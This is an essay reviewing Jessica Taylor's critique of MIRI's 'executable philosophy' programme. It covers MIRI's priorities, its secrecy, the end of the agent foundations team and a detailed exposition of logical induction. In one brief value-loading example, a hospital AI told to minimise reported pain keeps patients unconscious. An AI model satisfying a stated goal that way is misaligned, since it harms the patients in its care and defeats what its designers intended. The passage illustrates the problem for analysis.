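# Jessica Taylor's 2024 critique of MIRI's "executable philosophy"

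## Executable philosophy and the worldview built around it

Jessica Taylor is a computer scientist and a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 that works on the dangers of very capable AI. On 4 September 2024, she posted the essay "Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview" on the discussion forum LessWrong, as a link post to her blog, Unstable Ontology. She argues that Yudkowsky and MIRI tried and failed to complete a general account of how to reason and act that was exact enough to write down as programs, but she leaves open why they failed.

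Taylor had done some of the work herself. MIRI announced on its *Grants and fundraisers* page that she would join full-time in August 2015. By then she had written a paper with the MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and she was about to work with Owain Evans, at the Future of Humanity Institute, on algorithms that learn what people want from data even though people often choose irrationally. That November MIRI (2015) announced her paper on quantilizers, software agents that pick at random from among the better options rather than seeking the single best one, so that a mistake in the stated goal does less damage. MIRI reported her departure in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Taylor has since written that she left partly because she disliked MIRI's security policies and thought discussion of abstract research ideas mattered more, and partly because she expected advanced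 AI to take longer to arrive.

### What "executable" means

"Executable philosophy" is Yudkowsky's term for work on questions that usually fall to philosophers but also come up when someone tries to design a machine intelligence and make it safe to run. He explains it in *Executable philosophy* (2016), a page on the explanation site Arbital. The word "executable" is a pun. A computer executes code, and Yudkowsky wants philosophy to supply "ideas that we can compile and run". (Compiling turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, and it fails if the text uses an undefined term.) Entrepreneurs also talk about good execution, meaning getting things done in reasonable time, and he likewise wants adequate answers within years or decades.

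Yudkowsky's hurry explains why he takes reductionism as settled, along with the computability of human thought. Reductionism is the view that complex things consist entirely of simple physical parts under uniform laws. He argues that physicists have established the unity of the low-level laws better than any philosopher has established an argument against it, so the remaining question is which reduction is correct. He acknowledges that most naturalistic theories of a given thing will be false even if one of them is true. But the success of physics, while strong evidence about what brains consist of, is much weaker evidence that every worthwhile question has an answer in terms of causes and logic. His further suggestion, that we reduce things to a mixture of causal facts and logical facts, requires something close to that second claim.

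His example of a term that fails to compile is the "goodness" of a chess move. He asks the reader to imagine a philosopher writing twenty pages on it in the days when Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere automaton could play chess. The philosopher analyses good moves as those that are better than other moves. This makes sense in English, but a programmer who tries to code it finds that the routine for "good" has to call a routine for "better", which nobody has written, so the analysis brings the programmer no closer to a chess program.

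Chess provides an example of a definition that does compile. Leaving draws aside, a position is lost for the player to move if that player is in checkmate or if every available move gives the opponent a won position, and it is won if some move gives the opponent a lost one. A computer can check every part of this definition, but none has come close to finishing the calculation from the opening position, so a definition can compile without producing a practical program. Practical programs need proxies that take less computation, such as control of the center of the board. Yudkowsky warns against mistaking a proxy for the whole of goodness, an error called greedy reductionism. He wants the same discipline applied to moral goodness, starting by asking what algorithm would compute it, though he admits that rewording the question this way solves nothing by itself.

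Yudkowsky treats free will differently. Philosophers ask whether it is compatible with determinism, but he objects that "free will" may not mean anything coherent, so the question may have no answer. He starts instead from the fact that people find the question confusing. If thought is computation, some algorithm in the brain produces that confusion, and he asks which one. Saying that people evolved to feel free because the feeling was socially useful doesn't answer him, because it gives a cause of the feeling without explaining how the feeling works. He wants someone to explain step by step how the algorithm produces the sense of conflict. The work ends when the question no longer feels confusing, and one of his tests for this is whether we could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same way.

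I̶t is a clever move, and the guarantee holds if the premise about computation does.

But the guarantee covers a substitute question. Someone could know exactly which algorithm makes people feel torn about determinism and still want to know whether anyone deserves blame. Yudkowsky sees this danger and tells the reader to check whether the method has "merely chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem", but the check relies mostly on whether the reader still feels dissatisfied. He also says that a solvable problem need not be quickly solvable, so his argument gives a reason to think there is something to compute but very little reason to expect an answer within decades.

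### The quarrel with academic philosophy

Yudkowsky doesn't rely on philosophy departments for answers because he thinks their incentives are bad. Everyone in a dispute can keep publishing as long as it continues, and he repeats a joke that an unsolvable problem is, for academics, like a biscuit bag that never runs out. He thinks this is why the profession has never agreed that everything consists of particle fields with nothing irreducible added. As a result, he says, naturalists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, must keep defending the view that the universe is natural instead of analyzing morality within it. He adds that many philosophers never learned to notice whether a theory compiles.

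Others on LessWrong have made similar charges. *Philosophy*, a post subtitled "A Diseased Discipline", grants that a few naturalistic philosophers do useful work but puts the field's signal-to-noise ratio well below that of statistics or cognitive neuroscience. Taylor reports that Yudkowsky expects further study in his own tradition to supersede academic philosophy. Yudkowsky's explanation based on incentives is plausible, but he offers no data for it, and disputes would also last a long time if the questions were just hard.

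A commenter on Arbital's *Executable philosophy* also objects that professional philosophers hardly discuss "what is goodness made out of?" and that the example seems to be there to make them look silly. The commenter argues that anyone who already thinks moral properties are natural can ask what is good without mentioning AI, which only makes the discussion wordier. The commenter then asks what is wrong with defining terms clearly and weighing the arguments for each position, the conventional procedure that Yudkowsky proposes to replace.

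Yudkowsky holds that most philosophical issues worth pursuing can and should become subquestions of how to design an AI, "even as a matter of philosophy qua philosophy". In her strongest objection, Taylor asks how one would restate "Are there unverifiable truths?", or the question of when one thing is part of another, as a question about AI design.

The question about truth can be only partly recast as a question about AI design. If a program will run forever, nobody can confirm this by watching it, and any given formal system leaves it undecided whether some such programs halt. An AI that reasons about programs therefore needs a policy for how strongly to believe such statements. But a designer could write an excellent policy without learning whether a statement can be true when there is no possible way to check it. The question about parts is even harder to recast, because the designer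 can pick whichever notion of "part" makes the AI's model of the world work, while the metaphysician wanted to know which notion is right. Yudkowsky can answer that such questions are not worth pursuing. That is a sensible filter for someone building an AI, but as a claim about philosophy in its own right it needs an argument, and he does not supply one.

### Three formal tools

Yudkowsky did not start from nothing. Taylor picks out three existing pieces of mathematics, which she regards as formal relatives of ordinary common sense about what to believe and what to do. Bayes' rule governs how to revise a belief in a hypothesis H on seeing evidence E:

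$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

An exercise by Soares, listed on Arbital's *By Likes* page, illustrates it. In a batch of widgets, 10% are bad, and 12% of the bad widgets and 4% of the good ones emit sparks. Bad sparking widgets then make up 1.2% of the batch and good sparking widgets 3.6%, so a sparking widget has a 25% chance of being bad.

For decisions there is expected utility. An agent scores each outcome o with a number U(o), weights the scores by how probable each outcome is given an action a, and takes the action with the highest total:

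$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The essay *the bayesian mindset* applies the idea to travel insurance. A 1% chance of needing $500 is worth $5, so a $10 policy is a bad buy. This calculation treats dollars as utility, but a traveler whom a $500 loss would ruin has a different utility function and might sensibly pay the $10.

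Bayes' rule needs a starting probability for each hypothesis, and Solomonoff induction supplies one. Treat every possible program p as a hypothesis about what is generating the observations, and give it a weight that shrinks with its length in bits:

$$w(p) = 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as credible. Programs whose output contradicts the observations are eliminated, and the weighted predictions of the rest are combined to forecast what comes next. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. It is also uncomputable, because an exact calculation would require knowing which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without doing so. The most ambitious of the tools therefore fails the Arbital page's own standard that ideas be "effective" in Turing's sense. Taylor's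 early paper with Fallenstein and Soares addressed a consequence of this. Solomonoff's method considers only worlds that some program could generate, and no program can carry out the method itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains it.

### From the tools to a totalizing meta-worldview

Yudkowsky puts these tools to general use in the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* he applies the word "Bayesian" to beliefs that fit a coherent probability distribution and to decisions that maximize expected utility. Someone who thinks Bill is less likely to play jazz than to be an accountant who plays jazz has made a mistake, whatever Bill is like, because A can never be less probable than A and B together. The same rules apply in medicine and physics. According to a summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*,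 Yudkowsky divides rationality into finding out the truth (epistemic) and making the world more as one would like it (instrumental), and says that probability theory and decision theory do not fully cover the difficulty of being rational as a human.

Taylor calls the result a meta-worldview, meaning a set of rules for forming beliefs and making decisions, as distinct from a worldview, which is the beliefs themselves. On her reading, the Sequences set out the rules and then use them to argue for particular beliefs, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the expectation that an AI able to improve itself would do so very fast.

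Yudkowsky used these rules to argue for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds*, LessWrong's introduction to those essays, describes the controversy as a "proving ground" for Bayesianism and Occam's razor. In the rival Copenhagen interpretation, a quantum state follows the Schrödinger equation until someone measures it, and then collapses to one outcome. Many-worlds keeps the equation and drops the collapse, so every outcome happens in some branch of the universe. This adds worlds but removes a rule, which makes the theory simpler if simplicity means a short program. A reader whom Yudkowsky quotes at the top of *The Dilemma* found the argument convincing but was uneasy, since it seemed "almost too good to be true" to grasp what brilliant physicists had missed. The unease had some basis, because accepting Bayes' rule doesn't have to lead to many-worlds.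 The physicists Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack are also committed Bayesians, and they developed an interpretation of quantum mechanics without the many worlds.

The link is looser still for AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes an AI becoming able to write its own textbooks on AI theory and improve its entire design, which he calls "FOOM". He expects this to be fast by human standards if it happens at all. He notes that a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, though a two-year takeoff would serve his argument equally well. He thinks the AI would by default be unfriendly, built by researchers with shallow insights. Bayes' rule provides a way to revise the probability of all this but doesn't determine what the probability should be, so a person could follow the rules faithfully and put it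 low.

Taylor explained what she meant by "totalizing" in replies to a commenter under her essay. The commenter asked whether Newtonian mechanics or Euclid's geometry would count. Taylor said Newtonian mechanics would not, because it describes how matter behaves, is not a theory of how to do science, and nobody can extend it to other domains. The commenter then brought up decision theory, which holds that for any sequence of observations and any set of goals there is exactly one best action, and asked whether using it as much as possible would push someone into a totalizing worldview. Taylor partly agreed. She replied that the theory itself is fairly narrow, but that people can apply it to practically any decision, and that executable philosophy and the Sequences include more than decision theory. A totalizing meta-worldview in her sense is therefore meant to offer rules for every domain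 of belief and action, even if large parts of those rules are still missing.

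## Taylor's case that the programme failed

Taylor's charge of failure concerns those missing rules. She argues that MIRI did not reach what she calls "closure", a meta-worldview complete enough that anyone could state a real decision in its formal framework and, at least in principle, compute what to do.

1. MIRI has not built a Friendly AI, the older name for a very capable AI whose actions would be good for humanity, and has little hope of doing so. This teaches little, because a machine that makes things go well forever was never a likely achievement.
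2. Executable philosophy is the more informative project to judge. Closure would help people make decisions even if no computer could finish the calculations, so it is a smaller goal than Friendly AI.
3. Yudkowsky's essays and the mathematics behind them fell short of closure. They left open problems in decision theory, logical uncertainty and value loading.
4. MIRI tried to solve these problems by recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists, Taylor among them.
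5. The recruits made some progress but came nowhere near closure.
6. MIRI has now eliminated the team that did this work, so the project has unambiguously failed.

Most of Taylor's case holds up. It is weakest where she infers that a project failed because its team ended, since an employer can close a team for many reasons.

### The problems left open

Taylor's open problem in decision theory is how to derive the probabilities used in the expected-utility formula from a physical situation. Suppose a program plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns $4 and the other earns nothing. If the program treats its copy's move as fixed, defecting earns $1 more than cooperating, whatever that move is. If it reasons that identical programs must make the same move, cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns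 $1. The formula works with either set of probabilities, so it doesn't determine which to use.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity follows from logic, but which the reasoner has not had time to work out. Someone who hasn't looked up the trillionth digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. The standard rules of probability forbid this, because they require probability 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one, which only a reasoner who had already worked out all the mathematics could assign.

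Value loading is the problem of getting human values into an AI's utility function. A designer might tell a hospital AI to minimize the pain that patients report. That instruction is precise enough to compile, in Yudkowsky's sense, but the AI can satisfy it by keeping everyone unconscious, which nobody wanted.

In October 2016, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, repeated his list of five big problems in a public question-and-answer session (MIRI, 2016). They were how to handle logical uncertainty, how to choose the best action given a model of the world and a set of goals, how to learn about an environment from inside it, how to predict reasoners smarter than oneself, and how to work out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world. The last problem, which MIRI researchers also call ontology identification, arises if someone gives a machine a goal about atoms and the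 machine then discovers that atoms are made of smaller things.

Taylor explained in the same session that MIRI's researchers cared less about practical computation than about how one would build a system in principle, for instance with unlimited computing resources. Their failure to solve the problems is more telling because they had already set aside the difficulty of making anything run fast.

By Soares's own standard, though, the work was going well. He had said in 2015 that serious progress on any of the five problems within five years would thrill him. By October 2016 he counted serious progress on two, maybe three, thanks to logical induction, a theory of logical uncertainty that Taylor helped develop. But closure requires solving all of the problems, not just making progress on them. MIRI's leaders don't seem to dispute Taylor's estimate of how far there was left to go. In MIRI's 2024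 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on aligning smarter-than-human systems relative to what the task requires.

### How MIRI's priorities changed

MIRI has changed course several times. Bourgon recounts that its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the one around the Sequences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, decide and have goals, became a main focus in 2013. MIRI shifted its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions in 2017, and to policy and public communication in 2023.

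Agent foundations was therefore a top priority for about four of the eleven years between 2013 and the end of the team. Even in 2016, according to Soares, the researchers were splitting their time between it and a machine-learning programme that Taylor led. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size and did not try to expand it.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Taylor criticizes a different MIRI programme, so his statement is not evidence for her case.

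In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart wrote that MIRI was still supporting technical research programmes, though communication and policy now came first. By June MIRI had announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said this was because AI had advanced quickly and because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

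That judgment is about a deadline, so someone could agree with it and still expect the same research to succeed by 2060. But the deadline matters by Yudkowsky's own standard of good execution. He has missed his target if the answers, however good, arrive after the machines they were supposed to guide.

Time was probably not the only reason. Bourgon notes that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them to computers. On that view, the problems are too hard for the people now working on them. A commenter on the announcement asked why MIRI would drop research that needs time while campaigning to halt AI development, which would provide more time. Another commenter, writing as part of MIRI, replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent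 foundations in particular, though the commenter personally considered its existence a net benefit. None of this is an admission that the team was working on the wrong problems.

### Secrecy and the 2017 forecast

Taylor says that around 2017, as secrecy inside MIRI grew, she called its technical research likely to fail. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that she and other researchers were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. MIRI made its policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research public in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries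 about publishing dangerous AI work.

Her forecast is harder to confirm. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) mentions that she had just written up the key motivations for its research on highly reliable agents. This doesn't contradict her, since she could have explained the programme's motivations while doubting its prospects, but it suggests that any public pessimism came later in the year. Her 2021 account confirms the conditions behind the forecast, but she wrote it four years afterwards, and readers have to take her word for the prediction itself.

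Taylor's idea that secrecy hurt the research has better support. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until the team ended, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slowed the work significantly, although some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, part of the shortfall comes from how MIRI organized the research rather than from the method itself.

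### Who still works on these problems

Taylor supplied a missing part of her argument when a commenter pressed her on what had failed. She replied that MIRI had dropped the team and that she could see "very very few people" continuing to work on the problems. She said some solutions might come in multiple decades, but nobody seemed to be trying to push harder. Her case therefore depends partly on what happened to the people who left.

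They have kept going with little money. When Demski wrote his post in August 2024, he had been unemployed for over a month, had no grant, and had opened a Patreon page where readers could fund him. He planned to continue his research on "tiling agents", which concerns when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its important properties, such as those that make it safe. He treats this as a question about trust, since an agent needs grounds for trusting its successor's reasoning before building it.

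Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes two pieces by Demski on trust, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat called "condensation", and work by Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between levels of abstraction. These clearly continue work on the old problems. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on tiling agents, and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's related attempt at a mathematical theory of agents. It estimates that over a hundred work on testing what AI models can do. The figures are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the gap is too large to be explained by counting errors.

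Much of the money comes from one person, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), his 2025 grants were to include $593,000 for Eisenstat's research programme, about $200,000 for James Payor, who had published a small result on tiling, and $140,000 for Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL. Another $244,000 was for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which had applied on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. These grants total about $1.2 million, or 3.4% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year. In 2024 MIRI decided against handling the departing team's money as its fiscal sponsor, but in 2025 it was one of the two charities due to receive Eisenstat's grant.

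AFFINE has since tried to bring in new people. It scheduled its first seminar for 28 April to 28 May 2026, at Hostačov near Prague. Thirty participants came, and Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) says the organizers wanted people to hold the whole alignment problem in mind and not worry about producing papers. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, but this measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of progress on the problems. In a later funding request, AFFINE proposed to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months. Mateusz Bagiński, who created the network, has opened applications for another seminar in Portugal in January 2027.

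Taylor was right that few people continue the work, but their number has become a worse guide to its pace. The retrospective quotes Demski as finding that Claude 4.8, one of Anthropic's AI models, had passed a tipping point for him, so that he could "just keep going and keep making progress". The organizers caution that AI is better at well-specified technical problems than at framing vague ones, and much of what MIRI left open is vague. Still, researchers didn't have this help when Taylor made her guess of multiple decades, so it may turn out too long.

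### Three kinds of failure

"The programme failed" could mean that MIRI built no Friendly AI, that it did not complete the framework in time, or that the method of executable philosophy is unsound. Taylor notes at the outset that MIRI built no Friendly AI, then sets the point aside. Her evidence establishes that MIRI did not complete the framework in the time its leaders thought they had, but it does very little to show that the method is unsound.

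Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose someone starts out thinking the method equally likely to be sound or unsound, and supposes that a sound method would have had a 10% chance of reaching closure by 2024 and an unsound one no chance. These numbers are only for illustration. On learning that MIRI did not reach closure, this person should conclude:

$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{no closure}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

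The programme's failure raises the probability that the method is unsound only from 50% to 53%, because even a sound method would probably have failed. The probability would have risen to 83% if a sound method had an 80% chance of success.

Taylor uses this reasoning when she dismisses the failure to build Friendly AI as uninformative, but it applies to closure too. Closure requires a formal account of human values, which is a large part of what makes Friendly AI difficult, and one commenter put MIRI's effort at about ten people over about ten years. Another commenter thought it odd to declare the project of reducing thought to mathematics a failure because one institute had not finished it in a decade, when that project is at least as old as the Turing machine. Failing to reach closure is more informative than failing to build Friendly AI, since closure doesn't require a program that anyone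 could run, but it is probably not much more informative.

Taylor offers an unsound method as only one of several possible explanations for the programme's failure. Her title, which calls the meta-worldview itself "failed", is stronger than her argument.

### Did MIRI set out to solve philosophy?

A commenter asked Taylor whether MIRI had ever had an explicit goal of solving philosophy, and suspected that it took up philosophical problems only as a side effect of trying to create Friendly AI. Taylor answered that she didn't think anyone had used "solving philosophy" as a slogan, but that executable philosophy was plainly ambitious as philosophy. The commenter then asked how the method could have failed to solve philosophical problems if MIRI had never applied it to them systematically. Taylor replied that MIRI's research topics were philosophical problems, and named decision theory, logical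 uncertainty and ontology identification. She also asked how anyone could make a Friendly AI without solving much of philosophy.

Her reply is good enough for her argument. It isn't hindsight, because in the 2016 session, while she still worked at MIRI, she described the institute's ideal researcher as someone who could think about "thorny philosophical problems" and break off parts of them to formalize. Although MIRI wanted the answers for the sake of AI, failing to find them is still a failure.

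The commenter is right, though, that the failure was narrow. MIRI's team concentrated on how an agent should reason and choose, and didn't work on most of what philosophy departments teach. The commenter even considers Yudkowsky's treatment of free will a success for the method. So the team's record is little evidence about whether Yudkowsky's larger hope of superseding academic philosophy is achievable.

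Another commenter objected that whether philosophy needs to be made computable is an unsettled empirical question. Taylor doesn't answer this in her post. She takes the requirement from Yudkowsky and judges his project by it, which is fair, because a project can fail to meet its goal whether or not the goal was necessary. She comes closest to defending the requirement when she remarks that closure would have practical value, but a computable philosophy could be useful without being necessary.

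Yudkowsky's chess example partly supports both sides. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, without anyone writing down what makes a position good. That counts against the idea that a designer must analyze a concept before a machine can use it. But its programmers did have to supply the rules, including an exact definition of checkmate, and nobody has an equivalent definition for human values.

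## What the programme achieved: the example of logical induction

Taylor thinks the worldview had merits. Analytically strong people, who tend to work in science and engineering, could learn it fairly easily, and she thinks completing it would have had practical value. She also considers it effective for something so simple, but doesn't argue for this. One commenter under her essay cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when LessWrong users seemed to them to be some of the few sane voices, but the people who read the Sequences may have been unusually careful thinkers already.

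The research team also has admirers. When MIRI announced in June 2024 that the Agent Foundations team would leave, it praised the team's "stellar work", but farewell notices rarely include criticism. A MIRI employee's comment under the 2025 fundraiser post is more useful. A reader had asked which of MIRI's projects had been home runs and how MIRI could tell. The employee, giving a personal view, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee didn't praise all of MIRI's work, conceding that a different research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but offered no way to measure the team's success. Taylor names logical induction as an example of progress, and anyone can check that result against the proofs.

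### Where the rules of probability break down

The standard rules of probability do not allow a 10% chance that an uncomputed digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show why in a short derivation in *Logical Induction*. Taylor was one of the five authors.

If A implies B, the rules require B to be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is in fact true. Logicians count an implication as true whenever its conclusion is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and therefore

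$$P(1+1=2) \le P(\varphi)$$

A perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. If the digit is not a 7, φ must have probability 0, by the same argument applied to its negation. Faster computers would not fully solve the problem, because no program can give probability 1 to every provable statement of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty by 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed enforcing the inequality only after someone has proved that A implies B. But mathematicians form opinions about statements before anyone proves them. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture. The proposed rule gives no guidance on how much more confident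 to be.

### Beliefs as market prices

A traditional defense of the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't can construct a Dutch book, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea but count only betting strategies that an efficient program could carry out.

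"Logical Induction" treats each sentence of mathematics as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems day by day. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

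A trader is a program that places orders each day after looking at the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change, so that the market can settle on a price. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" is true at 49 cents, which makes its share a bargain, but false at 50 cents, which makes the share worthless. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would prevent the market from settling, but one whose orders change smoothly must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

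To score a trader, they value its holdings in every "plausible" world, meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects words like "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Write *T*ᵢ for the trade on day *i*, including the cash spent or received, and *W*(…) for the value of the holdings in world *W*. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

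is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a limit to what the trader could ever lose and no limit to what it could gain. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at $0.60 each. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20 without waiting for a proof of either. Repeating the trade would earn unlimited profit if the mistake continued, so a logical inductor cannot make it forever. If both prices were $0.40, the trader would gain $0.20 by buying both shares instead. The sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1. This doesn't reveal which sentence is true, since prices of $0.50 and $0.50 meet the condition as well as $0.90 and $0.10 do.

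Some bets on mathematics never pay out, because neither the statement nor its negation has a proof. Logical induction handles these bets by valuing shares in plausible worlds. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though neither A nor B will ever be proved or disproved.

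The central theorem is that a program can satisfy this definition. The algorithm in the proof runs through a list of all efficient traders, gives them budgets, and combines them into one "supertrader" in which traders further down the list carry less weight. It then searches for prices at which the supertrader's next trade could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies because of the rule about smooth orders. The supertrader's total gains can then never reach a dollar, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on stays below 1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the supertrader's gains would be unlimited too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

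### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more of the properties follow from these two. This is the best reason to think they found the right definition.

Some of the theorems describe where beliefs end up. The price of every sentence settles, because if it kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, with 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one. Reaching 1 and 0 in those cases isn't impressive on its own, because a program could price everything at 0 and raise each sentence to 1 when its proof appeared.

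The impressive theorems concern beliefs formed before the proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be provable sentences that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

where *P*ₙ is the price on day *n*. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms don't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the statement that its output on input *n* is one of those three numbers. From some day onward, the reasoner is nearly certain of φₙ by day *n*, even if running the program on that input would take until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones that he can't yet verify.

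Where there is no pattern to find, the prices reflect frequencies. For digits of pi so far out that no efficient method can predict them, the price of "this digit is a 7" before the digit is known approaches 10 cents, which the standard rules did not allow.

A logical inductor can also assign sensible probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If each sentence in a series states that its own probability on day *n* will be below 80%, those probabilities converge on 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by betting on which side of 80% they will fall. Roughly, the inductor also trusts its future probabilities: conditional on later assigning a sentence a probability above 95%, it already assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. Demski's later work on when an agent can trust its successor concerns a closely related question.

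Unlike Solomonoff induction, a logical inductor is computable and can have accurate beliefs about itself. In the limit, it also predicts sequences of data at least as well as Solomonoff induction, up to a constant factor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this predictive ability as universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

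Logical induction also assigns sensible probabilities to statements that nobody can verify. If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the probability that it halts stays above zero forever, but the probability that it halts within any computable number of steps falls toward zero as the days pass. This is a sensible way for an AI to reason, but it doesn't answer Taylor's question about unverifiable truths.

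### What logical induction leaves out

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first billion days, without changing whether a market is a logical inductor. So the criterion keeps the error in the $0.60 example from lasting forever, but permits it for any finite period. The theorem about provable sentences has the same weakness, because it sets no bound on how long the prices take to approach 1.

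The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It searches for acceptable prices by brute force, testing candidates against every way of labeling the traded sentences true or false. A hundred sentences allow 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, more than 10³⁰. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the blog post announcing the result, calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

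One desirable property that logical induction lacks is becoming certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it confirmed. No computable method can combine this property with fully consistent beliefs in the limit.

The gaps in decision-making matter more for Taylor's case. A logical inductor makes predictions about all of mathematics and has no way to concentrate on the one question that an agent needs answered by a deadline. It also doesn't settle the game against an exact copy. A program deciding whether to cooperate has to work out what would happen if it defected, but if it is in fact going to cooperate, its defection is logically impossible. A good reasoner should still have a sensible answer, as mathematicians do when someone asks what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm's performance on such questions as interesting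 but unclear.

### Was Bayesian probability enough already?

A commenter on Taylor's essay had read some of the paper and still didn't see why ordinary Bayesian probability was insufficient for mathematics. The commenter assigned probabilities to mathematical statements while doing research and had not noticed any problems with this.

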